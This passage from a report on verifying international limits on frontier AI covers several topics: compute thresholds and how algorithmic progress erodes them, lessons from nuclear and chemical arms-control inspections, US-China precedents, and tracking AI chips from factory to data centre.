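| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP per second, licence above 10^17 | 320,000 |
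| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP per second, licence above 10^18 | 320,000 |

The compute limits in the bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous model, and they consider setting the limit too high far worse than setting it too low. Some existing models took more training than their limit allows. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones with that much compute. The draft also bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to train a finished model further, since a developer could otherwise improve an existing model instead of training a new one.

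A cap on computing speed limits how quickly a cheat could complete a large training run. If the cap in *A Narrow Path* refers to peak speed, the largest legal machine equals 10,000 H100s and would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Under Aguirre's looser cap, the largest legal machine would need nine or ten months. Scher and colleagues would allow clusters of up to 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. In 18 days, such a cluster could pass their threshold for monitoring without anyone watching, but it would need about five years to reach their threshold for a ban.

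### Why a fixed threshold ages

These calculations unrealistically assume that algorithms won't improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP to train would take about 1.1 × 10^23, and the 16 unmonitored chips could train it in under seven months. To keep the same models out of reach, the parties would have to divide the limit by three every year. In a little over four years, the limit would fall to 10^22 FLOP, the draft's monitoring level.

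Higher limits have the same problem. A run at 10^27 FLOP now needs 320,000 H100s for three months. After just over three years of such progress, fewer than 10,000 H100s could produce an equally capable model, and satellites don't reliably find sites that small. Better chips also let the same work fit into a smaller building, though they don't change the FLOP count.

An agreement could lower the limit on a fixed schedule, but algorithms improve unevenly. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at once. Developers have also found ways to get better answers by using more compute at inference, which a limit on training compute does not cover.

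Regular reviews would be more flexible, provided the parties can agree. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the parties change the thresholds after it takes effect. An executive council would decide on changes, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, because a small body can act faster. But two members can deadlock, and a country whose laboratories had just found a more efficient method would have a reason to delay lowering the thresholds.

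Scher and colleagues would also slow the ageing by banning research that makes general AI more capable, which would require checks on researchers as well as machines. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could hold AI at a fixed level of capability forever. They would use verification to watch the newest models, so that governments can understand a dangerous ability and prepare defences before it spreads. If defenders needed more time, governments could restrict chip production and perhaps the largest algorithmic experiments, at considerable cost. Preparing defences is the more realistic aim, though it offers little against a danger for which no defence exists.

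### Compute, capability, process and use

Besides limiting compute, rules can cover what a model can do, what steps its developer takes, or how people use it.

| Kind of rule | Example | Precision | Cost of checking | Fit to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | No training run above 10^25 FLOP | High | Moderate for known chips, high if inspectors must search for hidden ones | Loose, and looser each year |
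| Capability | No release of a model that doubles success in the agreed trial | Moderate, depends on the trial | High, and repeated for each major update | Fairly close |
| Process | Test every large model and get approval before release | High on whether the developer took the step, low on how well | Low for paperwork, higher for real scrutiny | Indirect |
| Use | No strike without an officer's approval | Depends on the wording | Very high across borders | Closest |

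The rules that fit the harm best tend to be the hardest to check. Schwab and colleagues note that a capability rule puts the burden on developers to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If testers fail to draw the ability out, they may just not have tried hard enough. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the Californian institute where Scher and colleagues work, describes evaluating frontier models' abilities as a difficult problem, though one that testers might catch up with if an agreement slowed progress.

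Process rules are popular with legislators because they do not require anyone to know the right limit in advance. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies get powers to verify the claims. A stricter version would require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular use of AI is safe. MIRI notes that airlines and makers of medical devices already work this way. But a developer can follow every step and still release a dangerous model. A rival government also has less reason than a domestic regulator to accept a company's account. The UN's *verification of frontier ai* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisers, finds that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

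Negotiators can use more than one kind in the same rule. The biological rule above uses compute to decide which models need a trial, a process to make sure the trial happens, and a measure of capability to decide the result. A crude measure that is easy to apply can select the few cases that need a more demanding one. The parties could also begin with a much narrower promise. One example in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* is the claim that certain chips are doing only inference and no training. Both sides would know exactly what that claim meant, though it wouldn't show that the models running on those chips are safe.

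### What researchers think of a line on automated AI research

Automated AI research is among the hardest dangers to put into a rule. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviewees disagreed over whether red lines were a good way to deal with it, but almost all favoured some form of transparency.

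One participant, a forecaster at a non-profit, said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger itself. A ban on AI that improves itself expresses the worry well but is ambiguous, because even a compiler, which turns code into machine instructions, can make software run faster. A limit on a benchmark score is clearer, but a model might exceed it without being able to do research, or stay below it despite having that ability.

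Others objected to the timing, since a line drawn too early could block useful work and one drawn too late would be useless. One frontier company researcher thought that a threshold fixed now could look "pretty silly" once models passed it and nothing much happened. Scher and colleagues have the opposite worry, that a fixed limit will become too permissive. Both could be right about different thresholds, so reviewers need the power to raise a limit as well as lower it. A second company researcher expected verification to be "a nightmare".

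Five of the 25 participants clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research, to rigid thresholds. Such reports would be useful because 17 participants expected that AI systems with advanced coding or research skills would increasingly be reserved for use inside companies or governments. But rivals would also need to verify each other's reports.

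The sample supports only limited conclusions, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people, not chosen at random, and fewer than one in seven took part. Opinions may also have changed since 2025. IFP, a Washington think tank, counted more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies who had backed the July 2026 call for tools to pace this research. IFP wants the US government to use its dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying them.

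Red lines are still useful, even though the complaint about drift is correct. A former frontier company researcher in the same interviews called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A speed limit, for example, ignores the driver's skill and the weather, but drivers and police can read the same number. Rival governments need such a number even more, because each will suspect the other of bending any rule that depends on judgement. Baker and colleagues recommend cautious thresholds with periodic reassessment where parties cannot target the danger exactly.

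For automated research, the rule might cap the compute a laboratory uses for experiments each month. The cap would stop some harmless work and miss a breakthrough made on eight chips. But a laboratory that wanted its AI systems to run ten times as many large experiments would have to exceed the cap or hide the chips.

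## Arms control verification and which of its methods carry over to AI

For half a century, nuclear inspectors have had to check what states declare and also find what they leave out, which has always been harder. Hidden chips would pose the same problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the inspectors' record under treaties on nuclear tests, American and Russian missiles, and the spread of nuclear weapons to new states. In each group, the strongest verification system has no known major failure, while weaker and earlier ones missed several secret programmes. However, the strong systems have faced very few known attempts to cheat, and nobody can count the violations that stayed secret.

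### Satellites and seismometers

SALT I, the 1972 agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles, relied entirely on national technical means, the satellites and other intelligence methods that a state uses without the other side's consent. Moscow had refused inspections because it feared spying. Satellites were enough because missile silos are large and fixed, so analysts could count them in photographs. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the success of the talks to better satellites, since similar negotiations had failed in 1964. Treaties also made satellite monitoring easier by forbidding states to jam satellites or put nets over mobile missiles.

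Nuclear tests can be detected from far away. An underground explosion sends waves through the rock, seismometers in other countries record them, and analysts work out the location from the different arrival times. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a network of about 300 stations that monitor seismic waves, sound in the oceans and the air, and airborne radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's known tests. The treaty's verification work cost about $100 million in 2020. The treaty has never entered into force because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. If the treaty were in force, inspectors could visit the site of a suspected test with the approval of 30 of the 51 members of its executive council.

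An earlier treaty limited American and Soviet nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but seismic waves give only a rough estimate of an explosion's energy, and the two governments disagreed about how to calculate it. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site with their own instruments, so that both could calibrate their seismometers. Both countries ratified the treaty two years later. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use this Joint Verification Experiment as an example of rivals developing verification methods together.

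### Lists, inspectors and tape measures

The INF Treaty of 1987 abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of them sat on launchers that could move at night, so satellites were no longer enough to verify compliance. The two countries exchanged lists of their missiles, with locations and dimensions, and sent inspectors to check. START I in 1991 and New START in 2010 applied the same method to long-range weapons. The treaties allowed between 10 and 28 inspections a year, and the inspectors mostly counted things and measured them with simple tools.

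Detailed lists are useful even if a state lies. If Russia reported only its total number of missiles, American inspectors would have to know about most of its bases to prove the figure wrong. If it reports ten missiles at a particular base and inspectors find twelve, that one visit proves the report wrong. Serial numbers also make it harder to substitute another missile for a missing one.

A team of about 30 foreign monitors lived near each of three missile plants and checked everything leaving the gates that was big enough to hold a banned missile, but never went inside. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, because the two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads.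 New START dropped the permanent monitors, who had reportedly been expensive and not very useful.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of secretly testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Baker tentatively counts this as a success for American monitoring, especially national technical means. Detection didn't save the treaty, which the United States left in 2019. The five years between the accusation and the withdrawal give some support to sceptics such as the think tank NIPP (2026), which complains that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process.

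New START also ended for political reasons. It was due to expire on 5 February 2021, but the Biden administration agreed with Russia to extend it unconditionally for five years, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process a year after invading Ukraine in 2022. The treaty expired in February 2026. The inspectors' methods had not failed, but inspections require the continued consent of both governments.

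States usually insist on being able to leave a treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mostly explain how one state may leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), for example, lets a member withdraw if it cites extraordinary events. North Korea did so, and the United Nations still does not recognise the withdrawal. For a limit on AI training, Finke recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. This is meant to let members leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement starts building enough computing power to catch up.

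### Accounting for nuclear material

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons must accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency concentrates on uranium and plutonium because getting them in usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb. Both materials are also rare and radioactive, so inspectors can track them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its inspections around two numbers. A "significant quantity" is its estimate of how much material a state needs for one weapon, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The detection-time goal is based on how long a state would need to turn stolen material into a weapon. Inspectors come every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, so that they would notice a theft before the weapon was ready. For the most sensitive material, they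 measure a random sample of containers, aiming for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a theft. Critics think that a state could make a bomb with an eighth to a half of a significant quantity, and that modern enrichment is too fast for this inspection schedule.

The accounting itself is simple:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

A store of sealed cans should have no nuclear material unaccounted for, but a plant that dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium can never measure everything exactly. If the plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The International Atomic Energy Agency therefore backs up the accounts with cameras, seals and checks of the building's design.

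Until 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected only the facilities that Iraq declared, and it missed a nuclear weapons programme in undeclared buildings, some of them next door. Iraq had nearly succeeded when it lost the Gulf War and the programme was discovered. According to Baker, historians suggest that the designers of the inspections expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants, thought most states incapable of building them, or believed that no government would let inspectors roam freely. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities under the same kind of agreement without the agency noticing.

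Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement the agency adopted in 1997. States that accept it must declare related activities, such as making centrifuges. Inspectors can ask to visit almost any location and wipe surfaces with a cloth to pick up particles of nuclear material, which are hard to clean away completely. Inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran this way.

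The agency still depends heavily on tips from national intelligence services to know where to look. It also reaches conclusions slowly, and for 2021 it had not finished evaluating 60 of the 132 states with a protocol in force. Many states have never joined, because each has to ratify the protocol separately.

Finke attributes governments' acceptance of such intrusion to 1960s leaders' strong belief that nuclear war threatened everybody. The nuclear powers also opened their own commercial plants to inspection, which eased other countries' fears that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds that the agency helps its members with peaceful nuclear energy, and suggests sharing the benefits of AI in a similar way.

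### A right to inspect anywhere, and a treaty with no inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997. By 2023, its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles under routine inspections. The convention also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the executive council can stop the inspection. The host may protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment, removing papers and logging off computers, but it must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

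In the convention's first 25 years, no member used this right. Governments suspected that Syria had kept some chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and the convention's investigators later blamed Syrian forces for several attacks. Members still pursued the matter by other means. An accuser risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and may have to expose an intelligence source to show them where to look. The right may still have deterred some violations, though this is hard to establish.

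The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no verification system. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union joined and then expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was from defectors, beginning with the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

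Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection system, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. AI resembles biology more than nuclear physics because the same equipment can serve peaceful or military purposes, and private companies own most of it. A fermenter, for example, can grow a vaccine or a weapon.

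### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman ask why states continue arms races when both sides could save money by agreeing to stop. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but a state that wants to prove its honesty could let inspectors in. In their mathematical model, if inspections had no side effects, some level of openness would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

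Inspections do have side effects, because inspectors who visit a base to look for banned missiles also learn how to attack it. A deal therefore needs a level of openness, t, that satisfies

t_min ≤ t ≤ t_max,

where t_min is the least openness that would deter cheating and t_max is the most that the inspected state can safely allow. In the deterrence example with which this subject began, a cheat had to face a two-thirds chance of detection. If the state could safely allow only enough access for a 50% chance, no inspection system would satisfy both governments, even if both wanted to keep the agreement.

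Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security service that both hid weapons work and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

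The same problem limited what states could agree to between the world wars. Spies could easily see a battleship under construction, so the great powers capped large warships without inspections. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit them because they would have seen the "bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty described its low stocks.

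In the INF talks, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The treaty became possible after both sides settled for narrower access. At one plant, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. In terms of the model, the sensor improved detection without increasing exposure.

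Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, but this figure doesn't show how much of that spending better inspections could have prevented. Vaynman's later book argues that domestic uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

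Frontier AI looks like a severe case of the trade-off. The same machines in a data centre may hold a company's most valuable model, its customers' files and military work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a further dilemma with technologies that have both civilian and military uses, which is that states want to limit military competition without giving up the civilian benefits. Coe and Vaynman suggest, as one remedy, a third party that sees everything and reports only whether the state is complying. Both governments would have to trust it, which is difficult when the secret is a file that one dishonest inspector could copy.

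### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear scientists tried to replace the trusted third party with a machine. A government that promises to dismantle a warhead has to show that the object in the container is a real warhead, but the measurements that would prove this also reveal its design. New START dealt with a similar problem by letting inspectors count the warheads on a missile while soft covers hid the warheads' shape.

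An information barrier lets an inspector check an object in a closed container without seeing the measurements. A detector measures the radiation from the container, and a computer compares the readings with agreed criteria, such as whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. The inspector sees only a green or a red light. American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built one together, but no treaty has used one. The host has to be sure that the equipment doesn't store or leak the readings, and the inspector has to be sure that it doesn't show green regardless of what is in the container.

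In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a warhead check that never records the secret. They borrowed the idea from zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography, which let one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The inspector needs one warhead known to be genuine, perhaps taken from a missile picked at random. The following example uses invented numbers to show roughly how the procedure works.

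1. The host knows that when a neutron beam passes through a genuine warhead, 300 neutrons reach a particular detector. In secret, it sets that detector to start at 700. Where 450 neutrons would arrive, it starts the detector at 550.
2. The inspector shines the beam through the object. If it is genuine, every detector ends at about 1,000, so the result contains no information about the design.
3. If the object is a fake that lets 400 neutrons through to the first detector, the total there is 1,100. Random variation is only about 32, so the difference stands out.
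4. The host could try to hide the fake by starting the detector at 600. To prevent this, it must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set to use on the genuine warhead and which on the object under test. A rigged set has a 50% chance of ending up on the genuine warhead, where it gives the wrong total. After ten rounds, a cheat has less than one chance in a thousand of escaping.

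Researchers have since demonstrated the method on metal cubes. It shows that inspectors can sometimes get a reliable answer without seeing what they are checking. The idea may work better for computers than for warheads. According to Lawfare, cryptographic techniques already let one party run an agreed program on private data and prove to another that the result is correct. The difficulty is that inspectors can compare a warhead with a genuine one, but nobody has an AI model that both governments accept as the standard of safety.

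### What carries over

| Method | What it measures | AI counterpart | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites (SALT I) | Number of silos | Pictures of large data centres | Any view of what the chips are doing |
| Seismic network (test bans) | Shock waves from a forbidden explosion | None; electricity use comes closest | A signal that crosses borders and comes only from the forbidden act |
| Data exchange and inspection (INF, START, New START) | Number, place and type of missiles | Lists of chips by serial number, checked on site | The link between the object and the violation |
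| Monitors at factory gates (INF, START I) | Large objects leaving a plant | Checks on chips leaving factories and data leaving data centres | Size, since a model's weights fit on a few drives |
| Material accounting (IAEA) | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Chip-hours, compared with declared jobs | A stable figure for how much is dangerous |
| Environmental samples (Additional Protocol) | Stray nuclear particles | Computer logs and leftover files | Traces that are hard to erase |
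| Challenge inspections (Chemical Weapons Convention) | Evidence at a suspect site | Short-notice visits to data centres and laboratories | Time, since an operator can delete files in minutes |
| Information barriers and zero-knowledge checks | Whether a warhead is genuine | Tests on a secret model that reveal only the result | An agreed reference object |

Data exchange and inspection carry over best. Frontier training needs large sites. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so there are few places where a chip could leave production unrecorded. Chips are also easier to account for than plutonium because they can be counted individually, so the records should match the count exactly. Unlike hidden plutonium, which stays useful for generations, hidden chips lose their value within years as better ones arrive. Inspection also looks affordable. Baker estimates that inspecting large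 AI data centres would cost roughly the same as nuclear inspections or less. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022, less than the cost of the largest AI models of 2025.

Accounting carries over to AI, but it has to track how long chips run as well as how many there are. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, an H100 does 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the run takes about 7 million chip-hours. This is AI's closest equivalent to the IAEA's "significant quantity" of nuclear material. A thousand chips would need more than nine months to finish the run, so quarterly inspections could catch it. Ten thousand chips would need 29 days, so even monthly inspections might come too late. The figure also shrinks as algorithms improve, whereas the IAEA can keep using 8 kilograms for plutonium.

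Chip-hours measure how much work a machine did, but not whether the work was permitted. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* contrasts this with uranium, where the level of enrichment indicates the purpose because reactor fuel needs far less enrichment than a weapon. The same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work, and computations "do not leave physical traces". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that without special tools, even an inspector in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its work.

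Copying is an even bigger problem for the accounting method. An inventory can reveal the theft of 8 kilograms of plutonium because the store is left 8 kilograms short, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Once a forbidden model exists, no inventory will reveal how many copies there are, so verification has to concentrate on the training run and on the large numbers of chips needed to run the model widely.

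Challenge inspections would need the biggest changes. The chemical rules let a host log off its computers to protect unrelated secrets, but in an AI inspection the inspectors would need to examine those computers. A delay of 108 hours would let an operator delete almost anything. Inspectors would need records that the operator could not alter afterwards, such as hashes handed over in advance. They might also need much wider access. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* favours inspecting whole laboratories, with each country auditing the other's, and argues that this already makes an international slowdown technically possible.

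### Whether AI can be measured

Baker drew "qualified optimism" from the nuclear record. Baker considers training on very large numbers of specialised chips, and assumes that the chips have built-in features that help inspectors, such as a log that shows signs of tampering. Governments would object on grounds of secrecy, cost and lack of precedent, and Baker compares each objection with one that states overcame in a nuclear treaty. States might not want to reveal where their data centres are, for example, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were.

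Before states can rely on chip checks, engineers have to make them secure, affordable and protective of private data. Governments also have to set up a limited system early that they can expand quickly when politics allows. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew this way. The IAEA began with research reactors, expanded to all declared facilities, and gained real powers to look for undeclared ones only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program.

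Baker's study, which Baker carried out mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, shows that governments have accepted comparable burdens before. This evidence is weakened by coming from negotiations that succeeded. Coe and Vaynman count the many that failed, often over inspections. Baker also concedes that states currently give AI security a fairly low priority and so may accept less of a burden.

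Fujimoto and Benz are more doubtful. They argue that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts on either side can check against objective standards. AI has no similar way to detect a harmful outcome in advance. Researchers are trying to understand what happens inside models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Fujimoto and Benz also repeat Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's point that AI develops quickly inside private companies, while governments built nuclear weapons over decades. The technology may change before negotiators finish.

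Inspectors can monitor AI chips and their use by counting processors, metering electricity, recording the traffic between machines and comparing all of it with a declared computing job. Harack and colleagues examined several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions and concluded in 2025 that states could verify many of them without speculative technology, and some with existing hardware. With a serious effort, rules on AI in data centres could become verifiable within a few years.

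The disagreement is partly about which promise a state wants to check. Fujimoto and Benz write about military AI, where the question is how a system will behave in a crisis, and no instrument measures that. Physical evidence can, however, support a promise to limit training compute. Arms control also relied on indirect measures. A neutron count identified an SS-20 but did not measure how dangerous it was, and the treaty worked because both governments had agreed that the missile type was what mattered. States could agree to treat compute the same way, although they would have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved.

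### What the United States and China have let each other check

The United States and China have never had an inspection treaty like those between Washington and Moscow, and their existing understandings on AI help little with verification. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) calls the talks a cautious but meaningful step, but considers transparency and verification difficult where AI and nuclear weapons intersect. Later in 2024, the two governments issued a joint statement on human control of nuclear decisions. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, each side had decided on the restraint for its own reasons, and they negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement but not adherence to it.

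Shih and colleagues look for lessons in past cooperation between the United States and China, and want research on verification that both sides can trust. American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories tried something similar in the 1990s, when they worked together on protecting and accounting for nuclear material. In 1998 they demonstrated the equipment at an institute near Beijing, but the programme collapsed the next year after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Joint research on AI verification would face the same suspicion, because expertise in securing models is also partly useful for stealing them.

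China admits international inspectors. The IAEA works there alongside two Chinese nuclear bodies, and *Local detours on a narrow path* suggests this arrangement as a precedent for AI. But as a recognised nuclear power, China chooses which civilian facilities to offer for inspection. The inspections therefore show that Chinese institutions can work with foreign inspectors, but not that Beijing would open a site it considers sensitive.

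The most encouraging precedent comes from accounting. For years China refused to let American regulators see the working papers behind the audits of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly on grounds of state secrecy. In 2020 Congress passed a law to remove those companies from American exchanges if China kept refusing. Two years later the governments reached an agreement, and American inspectors spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong examining audits they had chosen themselves. In December 2022 they reported complete access for the first time.

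China allowed inspection of records it had called secret, at a site outside the mainland, because its companies would otherwise have lost access to American capital. The inspections were one-way, and the records were far less sensitive than the weights of a frontier model. No Chinese or American AI laboratory yet faces a comparable penalty for keeping the other country's inspectors out.

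## Finding and counting AI chips

The American auditors in Hong Kong knew which Chinese companies to ask about from their New York listings, but nobody has a similar list of the world's AI chips. A state could let inspectors into every data centre it declares and still train a forbidden model on undeclared chips. A verifier therefore has to track new chips from the factory, trace those already sold, and search for sites missing from the records.

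In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue for putting more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret data centres. Few factories can make the chips, but almost any large building could hide a data centre, and developers are learning to train one model across several sites. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors account for every new chip, they need to search for hidden sites only when the agreement starts, because nobody can supply new sites with chips afterwards.

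### From the factory to the register

An advanced AI chip starts as a pattern that a lithography machine prints on a silicon wafer with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates around 90% of the most advanced processors, and Scher and colleagues think only two or three of its plants run the production process behind most AI chips. Another plant then packages each processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor from idling. Manufacturers build the finished chips into servers, which customers install in data centres.

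| Stage | Main firms | What inspectors could count |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | EUV machines built, moved and in use |
| Processors | TSMC | Wafers, and working processors cut from them |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks, and the plants that receive them |
| Packaging | TSMC | Finished chips, by serial number |
| Sale | Nvidia, which designs most AI chips; also AMD, Huawei and others | Buyers and quantities |
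| Servers | Dell, HPE, Supermicro, Lenovo | Chips in each machine, and its destination |
| Installation | Data centre operators | Chips in the racks, compared with the register |

Inspectors can compare the counts from different stages of production. In a hypothetical example, each chip needs five memory stacks. If the memory makers deliver a million stacks and the packaging plant reports 180,000 chips, enough memory for 20,000 chips is unaccounted for.

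Finished chips are easy to count exactly, but processors on a wafer are not, because many of them don't work. If a plant makes a million processors and reports that 40% failed when only 35% did, it can hide 50,000 working processors. It would still need memory for them, so inspectors can check the processor count against the memory count. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also count a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. It would stop production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor, and the parties could cap the total number of chips made each year.

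Taiwan's status makes this politically awkward. China claims the island, so Taiwan could hardly be an ordinary member of a treaty led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an existing nuclear arrangement. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

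The draft would require each government to register the chips in every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Governments would have 120 days to list the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and how they connect to each other. They would then update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

A serial number on a label is easy to copy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a possible remedy, the physical unclonable function, which identifies a chip by tiny manufacturing differences in its silicon but needs more research. Inspectors can start with simpler methods, counting the chips in a data centre by hand and installing cameras to make sure that none leave.

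### Checking where a chip is

A chip can also help to prove its own location. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2.

Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip that replies to a server within 4 milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of it, and is probably much closer, because signals travel more slowly in optical fibre and rarely take the straightest route. If an exporter says a chip is in Singapore when it is in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, the round trip from a Singapore server will take at least 25 milliseconds.

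A cheater can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near the server. A slow reply may only mean that the network is busy. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could cover the world for less than $1 million over several years, and rates the software version feasible in the near term. Nvidia's H100 already has a secure area that could hold the key.

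Scher and Thiergart explain that anyone who extracts a chip's key can have another computer answer in its place, and a state with a good laboratory is much more likely to manage that than a smuggler. The check is also too coarse to replace inspections. Moving a chip 5 kilometres changes the reply time by about 0.03 milliseconds, which is easily lost in network delays, so the server can't tell a declared data centre from a nearby warehouse. That imprecision makes the method easier for states to accept, since it need not reveal exactly where their chips are. But a chip that stops replying may be broken, switched off or in the wrong country, so someone has to check in person.

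### American law and Chinese chips

The United States is close to requiring some form of location check on the chips it exports. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes three chip measures, and the House could vote on it within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) identifies the measures as the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. None of the three had become law by 9 December.

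The Chip Security Act would let chips be tracked through facility inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately said the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed Foster's account, but it is consistent with Ansari's assessment of the technology.

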